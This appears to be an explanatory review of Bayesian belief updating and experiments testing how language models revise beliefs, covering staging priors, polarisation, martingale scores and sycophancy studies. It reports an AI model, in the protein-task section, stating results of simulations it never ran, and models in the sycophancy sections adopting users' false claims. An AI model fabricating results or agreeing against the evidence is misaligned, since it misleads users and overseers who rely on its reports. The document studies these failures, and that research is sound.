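A prior of 0.5 for staging depends on how the possibilities are divided, so it is less neutral than it may look. It follows from the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. The probability that the sides are under 2 centimetres is 1/3 if equal ranges of length are treated as equally probable, but 1/5 if equal ranges of area are. Likewise, staging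 has a probability of 0.5 if the possibilities are "real" and "staged", but 0.75 if they are "real", "staged by the developer", "staged by a researcher" and "staged by the user". The cap on the reports then falls from 2 to 1.33 without any new evidence.

### Evidence about the setting

More reports can't raise the claim's probability above the cap, but evidence about the setting can. Suppose the reasoner with *s* = 0.5 has seen ten reports and then checks something that would be hard to fake. The result is 1,000 times as probable in a real setting as in a staged one, and it has nothing to do with the claim. The probability of staging falls from 0.999 to 0.50, and the probability of the claim rises from 0.002 to 0.50. If the result were a million times as probable in a real setting, the claim's probability would rise to 0.998.

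A result unrelated to the claim can have this effect because the reasoner had already learned from the reports. After ten of them, the claim was 0.999 probable *given that the setting is real*, but the reasoner considered a real setting unlikely until the check. The order of the reports and the check makes no difference. If the check had come first, it would have lowered the probability of staging from 0.5 to about 0.001, and ten reports would then have brought the claim to the same 0.50.

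An assumption held with only moderate confidence can therefore block one kind of evidence almost completely, but evidence about the assumption itself can remove the block. In this sense, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to its sources, as well as to what they report, can revise a background assumption in response to evidence. A language model could in principle do the same within a conversation, if its weights encode suitable priors and likelihoods. Lowering *s* directly, which is one way to interpret activation steering, would raise the cap without any evidence.

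The reasoner's wider model limits how far evidence can change its assumptions. The check was strong evidence only because the reasoner thought a stager would probably fail to fake it, and no check could count against the hypothesis that the setting was perfectly staged. Evidence also can't raise the probability of a possibility the reasoner has never considered. Even coherent probabilities may be useless for learning, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some coherent priors never let the reasoner generalise from what it has observed.

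### When shared evidence produces agreement

Bayesians have often replied to complaints about arbitrary priors by arguing that enough evidence makes the priors irrelevant. The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, paraphrases it as the claim that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they share enough data.

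Nielsen and Stewart state the theorem's conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people, *P* and *Q*, must see the same growing body of evidence, which must eventually settle every question at issue. *P* must also give probability 0 to everything to which *Q* gives probability 0, a condition called absolute continuity. *P* can then be certain (with probability 1) that the largest difference between their opinions on any claim will shrink towards zero. For *Q* to expect this too, the condition must also hold in reverse, so the two must agree exactly about which claims have probability 0.

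The condition allows large disagreements, such as *P* giving a claim 0.99 while *Q* gives it 0.01, but *P* may not give even 0.000001 to a claim that *Q* has ruled out. Nielsen and Stewart object that this assumes a great deal of initial agreement, which rationality doesn't require. Shaffer (2008) argues that wide groups of people have probably never shared the necessary beliefs about what is possible, so any real convergence happens only within narrow groups. The theorem also describes what the two people should expect, which may not be what happens, and agreement may take far too long to be useful.

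Two reasoners in the staging example can satisfy the condition about zeros and still never agree about the claim. If one starts with *s* = 0.5 and the other with *s* = 0.01, then as reports accumulate, the first's probability for the claim settles at about 0.002 and the second's at about 0.09. The theorem doesn't apply to the claim because no number of reports can establish whether the setting is staged. The two do come to agree about the reports themselves, and both end up expecting the next one with probability close to 0.8. The version of the theorem in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* is about this kind of agreement, in forecasts of future data. People can therefore make the same forecasts and still disagree permanently about what explains the data.

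### Rational polarisation

Seeing the same evidence can also drive people further apart. Psychologists have often treated this as a sign of irrationality, particularly since a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. In that study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't, and each side became more confident of its original view.

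*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern. In one of its examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes that Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger. The likelihood ratio for Smith being the stronger player is therefore above 1 for the first spectator and below 1 for the second.

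Jern and colleagues then ask when the same evidence can move the beliefs of two people in opposite directions if they agree about how everything in a situation affects everything else and differ only in their priors. Their beliefs must move in the same direction if background factors can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis. They may move in opposite directions if some other factor also affects the evidence, such as a source's honesty or whether a setting is staged.

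For the death penalty study, the extra factor might be what most experts believe. Suppose researchers reliably find the truth when the expert consensus is right, but are equally likely to get either result when it is wrong, because of bias. A supporter thinks it 80% probable that the death penalty deters crime and 80% probable that most experts deny it. An opponent gives each claim a probability of 20%. With the likelihoods that Jern and colleagues chose, one study on each side raises the supporter's confidence in deterrence from 0.80 to about 0.88 and lowers the opponent's from 0.20 to about 0.12, because each can attribute the unwelcome study to bias. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 study reasoned this way, only that its results can't rule it out.

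The pattern also doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. When they drew probabilities at random for the kinds of situation that allow opinions to diverge, opinions diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. Their evidence that people reason this way is weaker. They gave 417 people a medical case with two conflicting test results and varied whether the background information made one result look spurious. When they also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of those who had reason to become more certain of their diagnosis became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response among people who should have become more certain was to become less certain.

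A small change to the staging example makes it polarising too. Suppose that stagers prefer invented stories, so that in a staged setting a report has probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Two reasoners each give the claim a probability of 0.5. One thinks staging is 10% probable, and a single report raises their probability for the claim to 0.74. The other thinks staging is 90% probable, and the same report lowers theirs to 0.26. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, likewise finds that people who disagree about the bias in public information can polarise and go on disagreeing, however much of it they share. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can push Bayesians apart on every issue at once. But the paper also shows that Bayesian rationality rules out some stronger forms of polarisation, which involve more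 than the separate probabilities people give to each issue.

### Why updates should not be predictable

If no report appears in that last example, the two reasoners swap probabilities, with the first falling to 0.26 and the second rising to 0.74. They therefore know beforehand that they will disagree either way. But neither can predict which way their own opinion will move. Both think a report is as likely as not, so each expects to end up, on average, at (0.74 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.5, where they began. Nielsen and Stewart describe a similar case in which a fair coin toss is certain to split two people who agree, leaving one at 0.1 and the other at 0.9.

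This balance is an instance of the martingale property: the expected posterior equals the prior. For evidence that may or may not appear,

P(*E*) × P(*C* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*C* | not *E*) = P(*C*)

The two terms on the left are the probability that *C* and *E* are both true and the probability that *C* is true and *E* is false, so they add up to the probability of *C*. In the original example without staging, a report has a probability of about 0.2 and would raise the claim's probability from 0.001 to 0.004. Silence has a probability of about 0.8 and would lower it to 0.00025. The rise is larger but less likely than the fall, and the two cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

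The same arithmetic applies to suspicion. With *s* = 0.5, one report raises the probability of staging to 0.80, so the absence of a report has to lower it, here to 0.20. Suppose a reasoner treats agreement between articles as a sign of thorough staging and disagreement as a sign of careless staging. That reasoner becomes more suspicious either way and is not responding to the articles. If every possible result would raise the suspicion, the reasoner should have been more suspicious before looking.

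The martingale property makes real polarisation harder to defend as rational. A student who chooses a university where nearly everyone shares one political outlook can often predict which way their opinions will drift. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, such predictable drift is irrational whatever a person's background beliefs, so explanations like that of Jern and colleagues can't justify it. Dorst argues that the drift can still be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. Dorst also proves that, under a revised account of rational updating, predictable drift can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous.

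People may also reasonably expect to change their minds for bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who is confident that she is eating spaghetti and equally confident that in a year she will have forgotten it. She can predict that her confidence will fall, but she has no reason to lower it now. The martingale property applies to the changes reasoners should expect from evidence, not to those caused by forgetting or pressure.

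*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) defines the property as an average change in belief of zero at every starting probability, and uses it to test language models. The result of such a test on a batch of real questions depends on the model's priors as well as how it updates them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each claim in a set, but only 60% of the claims are true. Good evidence will then lower its confidence on average, and an observer who knows the 60% figure can predict the drop even if the model follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

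## Experiments that give models evidence

Everyday evidence, such as a newspaper report, has no agreed likelihoods, so researchers have no agreed standard for how far it should shift a model's beliefs. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) instead based the standard on each model's own probabilities. They measured the probability each model assigned to a piece of evidence under two rival claims, then checked whether the evidence shifted the model's odds between those claims as far as Bayes' rule implies.

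### Coherence with a model's own likelihoods

One of their examples is a text about literature that continues "My favourite author is", followed by either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The ratio between the model's probabilities for the two names is its prior odds. The researchers then insert "I prefer reading social observers" before the sentence and measure the odds again. In separate runs they put the inserted sentence after each name instead, and measure how probable the model finds it there. For two claims *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a piece of evidence *x*,

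expected update = log [P(*x* | *c*₁) / P(*x* | *c*₂)]

observed update = log [P(*c*₁ | *x*) / P(*c*₂ | *x*)] − log [P(*c*₁) / P(*c*₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over many cases. It is 1 if the pairs of updates lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if the two updates are unrelated.

GPT-4o wrote the material, which covered ten categories and yielded 6,460 comparisons. Imran and colleagues ran them on models from five families, all of them pretrained only, with no fine-tuning. Results for three of the families show the pattern:

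| Model | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of weights (0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability.

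A model can have a high coefficient without moving far enough, since one that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still score 1. The slope column, which should also be 1, shows how far the models moved for each unit of expected update. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by about 2. Imran and colleagues couldn't fully explain the shortfall, but they suspect it is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. Even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

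The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the model's likelihoods are reasonable. A model that treated horoscopes as strong evidence about the future could score 1 if it updated its predictions accordingly. Because background assumptions exert much of their influence through the likelihoods, a high score shows that a model applies its assumptions consistently, whether or not they are sensible.

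A model that is coherent on single sentences may not stay coherent through a long exchange. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same coefficient to models playing games, where each round brings new evidence about the opponent. The coefficient, measured on the models' internal states, fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of harder ones, such as a form of poker.

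### Reasoning that follows the starting view

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues gives a less favourable picture. It needs no likelihoods, because it only asks whether an observer could predict a model's change of view from the view it started with. If *b* is how strongly the model favours a claim, between 0 and 1, and Δ*b* is the change in *b* as the model reasons, they fit the line

Δ*b* = β₁ × *b*(prior) + β₀ + ε

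where ε is whatever the line fails to predict. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident of whatever it already favours. With a score of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.06 more at each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.2.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and assessed opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments. They also decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and system prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A system prompt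 that encouraged critical thinking made little difference to the overall average. But when two copies of a model debated each forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, so the tendency depends on how the model reasons.

The weak point is the source of *b*. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured the claim. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated at most 20 problems. So different readers got similar impressions from the text, but those impressions may not match the belief of the model that wrote it. People often open an argument by considering both sides and close it with a firm verdict. If a model's chain of thought follows that convention, readers will see a mild preference become a strong one, and the score will be positive even if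 the model would have given the same answer with the same probability throughout.

Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores, because such errors push the score down. If the judge rates the opening too high, the next rating will probably be lower, and the model will appear to have retreated from its view. In forecasting, the combinations whose scores were further from zero also made less accurate predictions. If the models had started out too cautious and then grown rightly confident, their accuracy should have improved. He and colleagues didn't establish the same link for the decisions about papers.

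*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) needs no judge because it uses multiple-choice questions, where researchers can read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Those answers add no information about the world, so they shouldn't move its probabilities in any predictable direction. The paper reports that the probabilities drifted at first, then settled after enough repetitions. This supports the finding that a model's own output can change its view without evidence, although the drift need not be towards the answer the model first preferred.

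These results are compatible with the rising coherence that Imran and colleagues found. Imran and colleagues had models respond immediately after reading a new sentence, whereas He and colleagues studied what models do with their own reasoning and say they did not test responses to external evidence. A model may respond fairly coherently to a new fact and then become more confident in its first impression as it reasons.

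### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

Reasoning can also make updates more accurate if the prompt contains everything the calculation needs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins so that no model could rely on what it had learned in training. Each protein belonged to one of eight classes, and the model could choose among six experiments to find out which. The prompt gave the prior probability of every class and the exact distributions linking classes to experimental results. The researchers could therefore calculate the ideal posterior and compare it with the model's.

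Without reasoning, five open models diverged from the ideal after only a few experiments. The newer ones often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it their posteriors were almost exact. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified proteins as well as an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. A harder version of the task has no formula for the answer, so a reasoner has to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code, it reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal.

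Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating being at least 90% and at least 95%, where the second can't be more probable than the first. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, the violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma. This fits the distinction that Smolin and Wilder draw between a model and an instance of it, since only the instance has access to its earlier answers and can keep later ones consistent with them.

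Models with time to reason can therefore calculate how much to update on evidence. But the protein task doesn't test their background assumptions, because the prompt states how reliable each experiment is. A model reading a newspaper has to estimate the reliability of the reporting itself.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how much models' belief in scientific hypotheses changes as evidence accumulates. It measures this in decibans, where a gain of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.37 decibans towards the truth on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39, which multiplies them by about 1.4. The smaller movement may be justified, because a model that already knows the relevant research should learn less from a description of it,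 and a model may also be right to think a particular result weak. Without an agreed likelihood for each result, the size of the movement alone can't show which model responded better.

Training can improve how a model updates as well as what it knows, and examples of good updating can teach this better than correct answers do. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to a user over five rounds. After each round, the model saw which flight the user preferred. One version was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, including some that were reasonable but wrong. Another was trained on the users' true choices. On new users, the first version made the same recommendation as the ideal reasoner 84% of the time and the second 69%.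 The original model did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

### How one model can be both stubborn and easily shaken

Users often complain that language models cling to their first answer, and also that they abandon it at the slightest objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, designed an experiment that separates the two tendencies. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a given city and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then told the model what another language model had answered and how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time, and asked for a final answer. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's, contradicted it or was missing. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could combine any answer with any accuracy.

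The researchers hid the model's first answer in half of the cases by replacing it with "xx". A person would still remember their answer, but a language model has only its context. The researchers could therefore compare the same model, with the same initial confidence, when its first answer was in the context and when it wasn't.

Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random, since software picks each answer by chance from the model's probabilities. A displayed answer is just one draw from those probabilities, which the model could compute again, so it gives the model no new information about the city. Displaying it nevertheless raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21. The model wasn't simply copying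 the displayed answer, since it rejected false ones much more often than real ones. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, it rejected the displayed answer 74.5% of the time if this was a false record of its first answer and 8.8% of the time if it was the real one.

The opposite tendency appears in how the model handled contrary advice. If an adviser is right with probability *a* and disagrees with the model, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the model's answer by (1 − *a*)/*a*. A model that is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. A contradiction from an adviser who is right 70% of the time reduces them to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.63. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. More generally, it should switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels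 of confidence:

| Accuracy of the adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than guessing, so the first row should show no switching. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have, so a general tendency to follow advice does not explain the result.

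Stubbornness and oversensitivity can therefore affect the same answer and partly cancel out. Gemma's confidence was 0.21 higher than an ideal reasoner's when its own answer was shown and it received no advice, and 0.30 lower when its answer was hidden and it received contrary advice. When its answer was shown and it received contrary advice, the usual situation in a conversation, its confidence was 0.09 higher. A reader who saw only that last figure might wrongly conclude that the model weighs objections nearly correctly. Which tendency is stronger will depend on how visible the first answer is and how the objection is presented.

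Kumaran and colleagues found both effects in GPT-4o too. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured an answer it could see, but the researchers couldn't compare its confidence with the ideal because they had no access to its token probabilities. Their ideal reasoner assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is questionable. The researchers told the model in the prompt that the adviser had been trained on the same data, so a careful reasoner might expect the two to make the same mistakes. This makes the exact ratio of 2.58 less certain, but it can hardly explain why a model would defer to an adviser it knows is guessing.

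### Taking support away

A reasoner also has to respond when evidence is withdrawn, for example when a newspaper retracts a story, and the right response depends on what other support remains. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this ability in about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. Suppose that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It follows that she will study late. Learning that she will study late if the library stays open casts doubt on this conclusion, because the library might close. But the conclusion still stands after learning that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, because that only adds another reason to study. Models that were good at withdrawing the conclusion in the first case tended to withdraw it wrongly in the second.

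Park, Lim and Choi (2026) show in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* that the difficulty persists in a much simpler task. The model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one case, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

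Ten open models all answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. When the models wrote out brief reasoning before answering, the lower figure rose to 74.5%. The written reasoning shows that models sometimes treated the loss of one reason for an answer as a reason against it. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, they excluded that candidate altogether and compared only the other two.

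In the AGM theory of belief revision, withdrawing a sentence is different from accepting its negation, and these models seem to miss a closely related distinction. The same weakness appeared in two sets of logic problems. On one, FOLIO, models answering directly were right 30.9% of the time when the answer should stay the same and 81.3% when it should change. The pattern was reversed in stories about where people and objects are, with 64.5% right when the answer should stay the same and 56.4% when it should change. The models also got many of the initial questions in these harder tasks wrong, so the candidate task gives the clearest evidence.

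Part of the effect may come from the conversation rather than the logic. A user who withdraws a statement and immediately repeats the question seems to be hinting that the answer has changed, and models are prone to defer to users. But when Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, accuracy rose by only 3.2 percentage points on average in the cases where the answer should stay the same. If the models were only deferring to the user, this instruction should have helped more. Fine-tuning on similar problems helped much more, but the benefit carried over only weakly to other kinds of problem. All ten models had 32 billion weights or fewer, so the strongest current systems may do better.

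*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that tests whether a model revises its beliefs when it should, keeps them when it should and ignores what it should. In one of its two tasks, the model gets a list of possible rules for sets of three numbers. On each turn, it sees one set, learns whether that set fits the hidden rule and must list every rule that remains possible. If 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the rule can't be that the sum is greater than 10. In the other task, the model must find a fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings. A program works out the correct list after every turn, so no judge has to interpret the model's words.

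Qwen3.5-9B, the better of the two models in the main experiment, often failed in the number task. When new evidence was redundant, it no longer gave the correct list in 47% of cases. When earlier evidence was corrected, which can make an eliminated rule possible again, it failed to revise the list properly in 60% of cases. After irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority or a complaint about time pressure, it changed a correct list in 84% of cases. Xu and colleagues counted a case as a failure if the model went wrong in any of three attempts, so these figures are higher than they would be for a single attempt. A model that erred in 20% of independent attempts would fail 49% of cases by this standard. In a smaller trial with irrelevant remarks, three larger models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates from 20% to 47%.

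A detailed prompt explaining how to keep track of the evidence barely helped Qwen3.5-9B and sometimes made its performance worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for how closely each list matched the correct one reduced the three failure rates to 6%, 8% and 19%. The model also improved on the circuit task, which it had not practised, and learned to resist irrelevant remarks, although the training contained none. Training thus changed how the model handled evidence in general, which instructions in the prompt had largely failed to do.

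The benchmark can define some remarks, such as an expert's opinion, as irrelevant only because it is a closed world where the only evidence is number triples or instrument readings. Outside the benchmark, an expert's opinion is often good evidence, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out such remarks might also ignore legitimate corrections. The training taught the model to apply the task designers' decision about what counts as evidence.

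### How wording changes the effect of a claim

The effect of written evidence can depend on its phrasing as well as its content. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased each of 3,458 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on 18 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In different prompts, for example, they asserted that London is the capital of France, attributed the claim to Wikipedia, reported that a professor believes it, or took it for granted in a question about something else. They then asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was, and counted a model as persuaded only if it answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

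Averaged over all the models, the most persuasive wordings included commands such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London", formal language, emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Tentative statements and reports of what somebody believes were among the least persuasive. Larger models followed the false claims less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models followed them less than models with only pretraining.

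Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a claim attributed to an encyclopaedia deserves more weight than one that "might" be true. But telling a model not to forget a claim supports it no more than plainly asserting it does, and angrily demanding that the model accept a claim gives it no support. By Bayes' rule, a persuasive phrase should raise a model's confidence in a claim only if people use the phrase more often when they are right.

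Every claim was false, so a model that never believed users would have scored perfectly, and the experiment can't show whether models accept *true* surprising claims for better reasons than false ones. Some of the wordings make agreement hard to interpret. If a user says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital, a model that answers "London" may be going along with the supposition. Du and colleagues measured acceptance within a single prompt, so they can't distinguish a changed belief from a cooperative answer.

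### Revising an answer and revising a standard of evidence

Most of these experiments measure the model's answer to one question, but a changed background assumption would show in how the model treats the next report. Kumaran and colleagues come closest to testing this. When they described the adviser as more accurate, the same contradiction affected Gemma more. A sentence in the context had changed how much later text influenced the model, with its weights fixed. But Gemma had no earlier assumption about this adviser to revise, and the researchers stated the adviser's accuracy instead of having the model infer it from a record of right and wrong answers.

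Two reasoners can also give the same answer but differ in how much later evidence would change it. Suppose two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One then sees 5 heads in 10 tosses, and the other sees 500 heads in 1,000. Each now gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the first person's probability rises to 0.73 and the second's to only 0.505. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies this distinction between a belief and the weight of evidence behind it to language models. Some of its prompts report a source's estimate of the probability of the next outcome, and say that earlier checks found the source accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. For a simple yes-or-no report, those figures correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 and about 1.2, so the same report should change the model's answer much more when it comes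 from the more accurate source.

Even there, the prompt specifies the standard. To test whether evidence can revise a standard, researchers would start with a source the model already trusts, such as its search tool, and measure how much one of the tool's reports changes the model's answer. They would then show the model that several of the tool's earlier reports were false, without saying what that implies, and give it a new report from the tool on an unrelated subject. If the new report had less influence than the first, while reports from other sources had as much as before, the evidence would have reduced the model's trust in the tool. If every source lost influence, the model might only have become more suspicious in general. If the model said the tool was unreliable but kept accepting its reports, the evidence would have changed what the model says about the tool but not its assumption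 that the tool's reports are true.

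## Experiments on sycophancy

If a user writes "I think the answer is B", a language model should consider B slightly more probable, because people are often right. A good argument or relevant expertise should raise the probability further. But models often adopt a false answer just because a user states it, even when they answer the same question correctly without the user's remark. This is called factual sycophancy, and it means that the model gives a user's stated view more weight than the support for it warrants.

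Sycophancy makes it harder to show that evidence has changed a model's assumption, because the model might only be agreeing with the person who presented it. Sycophancy has two main explanations. The approval explanation is that training on human ratings has rewarded models for agreeing with users. The evidence explanation is that models treat the user's remark as evidence, like other text in the context, and give it too much weight. If the approval explanation is right, the same claim should lose most of its influence when it comes from someone other than the user. If the evidence explanation is right, a textbook should influence models more than the user does.

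### How ratings can reward agreement

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference affects a trained model. They consider a user who states a false belief, and divide the model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward that the ratings predict for the reply, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. It follows that

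odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (*m*₁ / *m*₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the agreeing replies and *m*₀ is its average over the correcting ones.

Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting reply. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 2. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time before training would still agree less than 1% of the time with either β. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for odds, but the multiplier reflects what raters liked instead of how well the evidence supports the user's belief.

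The researchers took factual questions in which a user expressed a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an ordinary model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the selected reply became less sycophantic on most prompts but more sycophantic on those where agreement had scored higher, so optimising for ratings can amplify sycophancy on many questions.

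Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the raters are trying to reward the truth, but the model still learns to agree.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also derive the smallest change to training that would prevent the increase, though they didn't test it. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. It applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. If the developer applied it to every prompt, the model would also learn not to agree with users who are right.

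### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether it matters that the claim comes from the user. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, to two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. Different versions of the sentence attributed this answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. In another version, the wrong answer came from a lookup tool that the model called.

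Models adopted the false answer from all of these sources, but much more often from credible sources than from the user, and more often from the user than from an acquaintance with no stated expertise. The tool was among the most persuasive sources, but most models were nearly as likely to accept the answer when the user only reported that the tool had returned it.

The researchers also described a source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often when the stated accuracy was higher. Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a question has ten options and the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. If the source is right 20% of the time, its choice of an option multiplies the odds on that option, against any one alternative, by 0.2 / (0.8/9) = 2.25. At 90% accuracy the factor is 81, so a model that is only fairly sure of its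 own answer should switch. The source was always wrong in this experiment, but the models had no way of knowing that.

In another test, the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When models changed their answer, they adopted the source's more often than the user's, often by a large margin. If sycophancy were the main cause of these changes, the models should have favored the user's answer.

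The models might still have been influenced by expecting the user to read their answers. The researchers therefore told each model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. They checked that the models understood the difference and could act on it, using a points game in which the best move depended on whether the user would receive the reply. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

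Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a related pattern in four small open models. They gave each model a note with evidence against its wrong answer. The evidence was less persuasive when they attributed it to the user by introducing the note with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". The average share of wrong answers that the model corrected fell in all four, for example from 61% to 54% in Llama 3.1 8B.

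These results count against the idea that models agree to win the current user's approval. They don't rule out training on ratings as a cause. A model that has learned to agree may still do so when nobody is watching, and in both audience conditions the researchers said that only factual correctness would count towards the score. The two explanations are also compatible, since rewarding agreement could have taught models to give a user's word too much weight.

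### Suggestions before an answer and objections after it

Comparing models before and after each stage of training gives more direct evidence about where sycophancy comes from. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this for 13 versions of small open models, from pretraining alone through to the released version. They measured two quantities that the rate of changed answers combines:

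lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

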